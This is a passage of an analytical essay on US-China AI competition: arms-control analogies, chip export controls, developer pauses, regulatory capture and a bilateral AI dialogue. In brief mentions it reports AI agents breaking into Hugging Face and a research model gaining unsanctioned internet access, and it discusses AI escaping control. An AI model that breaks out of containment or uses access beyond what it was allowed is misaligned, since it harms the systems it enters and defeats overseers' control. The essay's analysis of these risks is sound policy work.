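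The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fared better than the Baruch Plan. Fifty years after its signing, only nine countries had nuclear weapons, although North Korea had left the treaty and built them. According to the same study cited for the Baruch Plan's failure, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, which gave both an interest in keeping the weapons from spreading. The treaty was also easier for the superpowers to accept because it let them keep their own weapons.

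Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty covered every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional, so inspectors who found one after the deadline did not have to work out what it was for. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

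The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and a laboratory that studies a disease for medicine looks much like one that studies it for war. This lack of monitoring made the treaty easy to break, though good monitoring was probably not enough on its own for the other treaties to succeed.

Rivals have also cooperated on safety without limiting their weapons. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's work on American help with the safety of Soviet, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons. Simple ideas were easy to share, but complex technologies required close contact between experts and enough trust to risk exposing secrets. Helping rivals control their AI systems might run into the same problem, because the most useful advice could reveal how the systems work.

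### How far the nuclear comparison reaches

According to Hatz, most scholars in this field reject the description of AI competition as a whole as an arms race. Unlike missiles, AI is a general-purpose technology that countries would want even if they had no enemies. The researcher Katja Grace instead compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person who runs may drown them all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI development has been less secretive than the nuclear race, and that American technology companies with an interest in competition have done much to promote the idea of a race with China. As the Air Force's missile estimates showed, such interests can distort perceptions of a rival even when no one lies.

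Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and can reveal which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Military uses of AI may also form an arms race within the wider competition. Belief in the missile gap had real effects although the gap did not exist, so leaders who believe they are in an AI arms race may act as if they are, even if scholars are right that they are not.

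AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that support both sides of the argument. Because AI has peaceful uses, a country that holds back gives up medicines and economic growth as well as power. But those uses also make a rival's progress weaker evidence of hostile intent than a field of missile silos would be. Governments made most of the decisions in the nuclear arms race, whereas private firms that answer to investors build most advanced AI. A government that wanted to stop would first have to control its own companies.

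Mistakes about AI may also last longer. Satellites disproved the missile gap because launchers were large and fixed in place. Inspectors may be able to count chips and data centres in a similar way, but they cannot photograph what a model can do, and tests of AI capabilities are unreliable. Better information would not always calm a rivalry, since it can help an attacker as well as reassure a rival.

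Secrecy may protect a leader less than it hopes. Hatz cites work by Toby Ord on the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, who passed on key ideas despite some of the strictest security of the war. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that a secret lead will give them time for it just before they build a very powerful system, because their rivals would probably be close behind.

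The risk of losing control of an AI system has no close parallel in the nuclear arms race. A bomb has no aims, so the first country to build one did not risk being overpowered by it. The nearest equivalent was the fear among the bomb's designers that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They settled that question by calculation before the first test, but nobody can yet settle by calculation whether an AI system more capable than its makers would stay under their control. During the Cold War, a government could believe that more weapons made it safer as long as nobody used them. But if an advanced AI system could escape control during development, its owner would be in danger before using it against anyone.

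## How AI developers and states behave toward rivals

Internal records of today's AI rivalry are still closed to the public, so outsiders have to infer the rivals' aims from their public statements and actions. The United States and China restrict each other's access to technology, but their officials also discuss safety. American developers call for a slowdown while preparing larger models.

### Chip controls and their loosening

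In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, soon offered China the H800, which kept most of the power of its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department extended the rule to chips like the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

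The Trump administration stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

In November 2026 the Trump administration tightened the rules again, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, so these countries now bear part of the burden of the rivalry between the United States and China. The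 new rules are meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

American officials talk about winning the AI race more consistently than they act to win it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but takes the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the government has not consistently pursued a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first, but private companies still build the most advanced systems.

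Selling chips to a rival may be an attempt to beat it by keeping it dependent, rather than a sign of restraint. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales in 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should become addicted to American technology. Other officials think denial works better. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions. The policy changes may therefore show which officials were winning an argument in Washington rather than how the United States as a whole ranks racing and restraint.

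### Whether the controls bought a lead

Nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have advanced without the controls. The research group Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If the controls had held Chinese developers to 80% of the American pace, the gap would have grown by about 2.4 months a year, or 7 months over three years. The gap shows no such steady growth. Either the controls slowed Chinese developers less than this, or those developers made up the difference with better algorithms, ideas copied from the leaders, and rented or smuggled chips.

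People on both sides of the debate over chip export controls cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American investors in January 2025. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, and it says the final training run cost less than $6 million. This shows that a developer can get close to the frontier with restricted hardware. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the controls, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence of a loophole in that version than of how controls without the loophole would work. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

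The controls probably affect China's total computing power more than the quality of its best model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones, so the controls explain only part of this difference.

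In the long term, the US chip controls could have the opposite of their intended effect. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, but Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, denying them chips helps the United States in a contest that ends within a few years, but in a longer one the controls may have helped to create a competitor to Nvidia that American rules cannot restrict.

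The argument that a larger lead gives developers time for safety work depends on their giving up some of the lead to do it. Trump and Bessent have both treated the lead as something to keep. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

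### How China has responded

China has responded to US export controls with its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths. Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the new rare-earth rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

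This truce resembles the restraint that the threat of retaliation can sustain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side had shown that it could hurt the other quickly, and each could see at the border whether the other was complying. Neither condition holds for AI development inside a company's data centre.

The truce did not end the dispute over technology. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the major disagreements that remained when the two leaders met again in November 2026. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that the meeting brought no tariff changes. Earlier that month, China Briefing had reported that China was proposing its own export curbs on AI technology.

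Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip in 2025. This is evidence against a short race to superintelligence, since a state that wanted it as soon as possible would probably buy every good chip it could. The decision is more consistent with a long competition, in which a state that expected the United States to cut off supplies again might prefer to build its own industry, even if that caused some delay.

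China's government had made domestic chips a priority by 2015, seven years before the American export controls, so the controls could have strengthened its drive for self-sufficiency but not caused it. They have also given Chinese officials an argument. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, says the United States contradicts itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The editorial doesn't show whether the government sincerely feels this way, as it would in the spiral model, or just wants better chips.

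### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China certainly competes in AI. Racing to superintelligence would mean something narrower, which is accepting less safety to get there before the United States.

Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving this way, at least in public. Its main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", sets targets for use, with intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Many Chinese developers also publish the weights of their best models, which lets American competitors study and run them. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage from a small lead would have good reason to stop them from doing so.

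Some evidence also suggests that China is racing to build superintelligence. Alibaba plans to build it, and DeepSeek says its goal is AGI. Under a 2017 national plan, China aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But a company's ambitions can differ from its government's, and a country can lead in AI innovation without racing to superintelligence.

A secret AI programme is harder to rule out. Western governments missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme for seventeen years. An AI programme large enough to lead the world would be easier to find, because it would need far more electricity and chips than the Soviet laboratories did, but a smaller one could escape notice.

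Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing. The official also thinks that China would show no public signs of racing half the time if it were racing, and 90% of the time if it were not. Seeing no signs should then lower the estimate to 19%. If a China that is not racing would also answer American restraint with restraint, the chance of a restrained rival is 81%. That is well above the 50% needed to justify restraint in the basic trust game, but barely above the 80% needed when being left behind is much worse. Two officials who agree about China could therefore still disagree about what to do if they differ on how bad being left behind would be.

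#### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes in the book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026, quoted by Rendall and colleagues) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) focuses on technology companies and describes them as "power brokers" in the supposed race.

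These companies have reasons to talk about China. If the public believes that a Chinese rival is close behind, a developer can argue that regulation would help that rival and that subsidies are a form of national defence. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Nvidia, however, has an interest in looser export controls, because it earns money from every chip it is allowed to sell to China. The industry therefore has no single message to promote, although most of its members benefit from the belief that America must build quickly.

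A warning can be true even if the people giving it have a commercial motive. Rendall and colleagues think that some of those who promote the story probably believe it, while others may exaggerate deliberately. They worry more that the story could become self-fulfilling, because China may feel compelled to race if it is convinced that the United States is racing.

### Developers who say they would slow down

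In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would favour slower development if others slowed down too. Amodei saw China as the obstacle, since an agreement with it would be hard to enforce. He suggested that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, only companies like his and Hassabis's would need to agree, and that they could do so. In this argument, chip controls are a win-lose strategy toward China that would make it possible for the companies to slow down together.

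A month later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind. The two positions are consistent, because a firm in a trust game holds back only if it expects others to do the same.

In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call.

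Bessent, answering for the government, said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He was speaking about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he held OpenAI's management responsible. He was right that no law forces a company to train its next model, but he did not address the executives' worry about slowing down alone.

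In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

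#### The pauses so far

Developers have also stopped some work without waiting for anyone else. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now trains these models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

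Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

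These pauses are evidence against the strongest claim about racing, that no developer can ever risk stopping alone, but weaker evidence that a developer would give up much. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's delay slows dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days and dealt with a fault in its own containment, which a purely selfish company would also want to repair.

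The pauses therefore do little, as costly signals, to distinguish a restrained developer from one that only wants to look restrained. Holding back a finished model could be stronger evidence of restraint, since the company loses more revenue the longer it waits. But that evidence is still ambiguous if the company can use the model internally to pull further ahead.

### Safety rules that also protect the leaders

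David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The concern has a sound economic basis. A $50 million risk assessment would add 5% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion a year, but 50% to the costs of one that spends $100 million. Rules with fixed costs can therefore protect large companies even if everyone who wrote them cared only about safety.

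The details of a rule suggest whom it protects. A law that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would exempt most small companies, while an expensive licence for every developer would keep them out. Amodei's proposed waiting period would mainly affect whoever had just built a much stronger model, usually one of the leaders. A government power to block training is harder to classify because officials could use it against a dangerous leader or a challenger trying to catch up.

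Self-interest and safety can also favor the same rule. A leading developer might sincerely fear a catastrophe and also notice that a rule slowing development would preserve its position. Its motive would then be a poor guide to whether the rule was a good one. The rule's value for safety depends on how much it reduces the danger, and an accusation of regulatory capture does not establish that.

#### What competition law allows

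Antitrust law gives companies a further reason to ask for legislation instead of making a deal among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition between members by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected this defence because competitors may not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

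An agreement among AI developers to slow down for safety could get the same answer, depending on its exact terms. Sharing the results of safety tests is less risky than agreeing on when to release a model or how much computing power to use.

Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, of inviting its only major rival to collude, because an executive had explained on a call with investors how the company would respond to the rival's choices. General remarks about wanting more time for safety are very different from what Valassis did, but a precise conditional offer would be more similar.

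Antitrust law still lets competitors lobby together for a rule that would restrain all of them, and any company may slow down on its own. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government could therefore remove much of the legal obstacle to coordination if it wanted to.

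### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November.

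The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not just superintelligence. Bessent wanted the talks to produce a common view of the main dangers, such as out-of-control AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

A channel for reporting incidents could help when mistrust drives a rivalry. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese network, China might think the US government had attacked it. With a prompt warning, China would know what had happened, and the United States would know that China knew. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, rivals recover from a false alarm much more easily when both know it was false.

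So far, however, few details of the channel are public. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) both found no definition of an incident in the White House's announcement. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A government that has to decide under pressure whether an event counts as an incident may keep quiet, especially if a report would expose a weakness in one of its leading companies.

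The American side has also limited what the talks can lead to. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

#### What happened in November

Bessent set out an ambitious agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

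The clearest result came from Bessent, who said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises the contrast between the two leaders, reporting Trump's warning that regulation could hamper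 innovation.

None of these accounts describes a separate session of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, the caption to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next round and did not indicate whether it had taken place. In the column, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had promised something close to this two weeks earlier, and neither government has announced an agreement on it.

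The military understanding limits how the two countries use AI but not how fast they develop it. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with their competition. It would also be hard to verify, since inspectors cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved one made by software. Still, the two governments reached the understanding three days after the United States tightened its chip rules, so hostile conduct on one issue did not prevent agreement on another.

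### The White House accord

At home, the Trump administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, three days after the announcement about China, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Sets Deadline for External Auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

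The accord is more specific than the dialogue with China. It names companies and sets dates, so outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. It also covers several direct competitors, so none has to accept the cost of an audit alone.

A voluntary promise to hire an auditor is much weaker than the law Amodei proposed. It does not oblige a company to wait before training its next model, and it changes the payoffs less than a legal penalty would. Its effect also depends heavily on what the auditors may see and whom they tell. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, outside evaluators make restraint easier because they shorten the time before a rival learns about a hidden model. An auditor who reports only to the company's own board would improve the company's safety controls but would not reassure competitors that they would learn about a hidden model sooner.

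### What conduct cannot reveal

Racing looks the same whether a developer is in a prisoner's dilemma, is in a trust game with low trust, or earns more when everyone builds quickly than when everyone slows down. The last case is a deadlock, and better monitoring would not change the developer's behavior.

Public statements are only weak evidence of which game a company is in. A company in a trust game might say "We would slow down if others did", but a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by saying this if its rivals believe it. Companies in either game might ask the government to restrain everyone, and a company in a deadlock might support such a law if it expected the law to hurt its competitors more.

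The table shows how a developer that follows its own interests would behave in each case.

| Observation | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game with low trust | Commercial gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Races while its rivals race** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Supports a rule that binds everyone** | Yes | Yes | Only if competitors lose more |
| **Holds back once it can see that rivals do** | Only if cheating would bring punishment | Yes | No |
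| **Races in secret during a joint pause** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Slows down when AI becomes less profitable** | Only if profit was most of the prize | Only if profit was most of the prize | Yes |

The first row describes most of what the public has seen, but it is almost no help in telling apart the three explanations (a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and commercial gain). Suppose an observer considers all three equally likely and expects a developer to race 95% of the time under each. Seeing it race would not change these estimates. But suppose the observer expects a developer that could cheat unseen to keep to a joint pause 5% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, 70% in a trust game and 10% under commercial gain. Seeing it keep to the pause would then raise the estimated chance of a trust game from 33% to 82%.

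Such an observation is hard for outsiders to make because the events happen in private. Auditors could examine records of computing use after a pause had ended, and employees could report hidden training runs. Court cases sometimes make internal documents public. The most useful documents would be those in which executives ranked the possible outcomes, for instance by comparing everyone waiting a year with nobody waiting.

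Anthropic's delay offers a small test because its competitors can now see a rival holding back. If they slowed down too, with no new law or accident to explain it, the case for a trust game would be stronger. If they sped up to take advantage, a prisoner's dilemma or commercial gain would be a more likely explanation. No response would be weak evidence, because a delay that amounts to two or three days gives competitors little reason to change their plans.

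Governments could better test each other's intentions by making offers that require the other side to give something up. For example, the United States could offer to relax some chip controls if China let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres. If China wanted mutual restraint and the inspections did not expose it to sabotage, it would have reason to accept. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that China intended to race or that it feared the inspectors.
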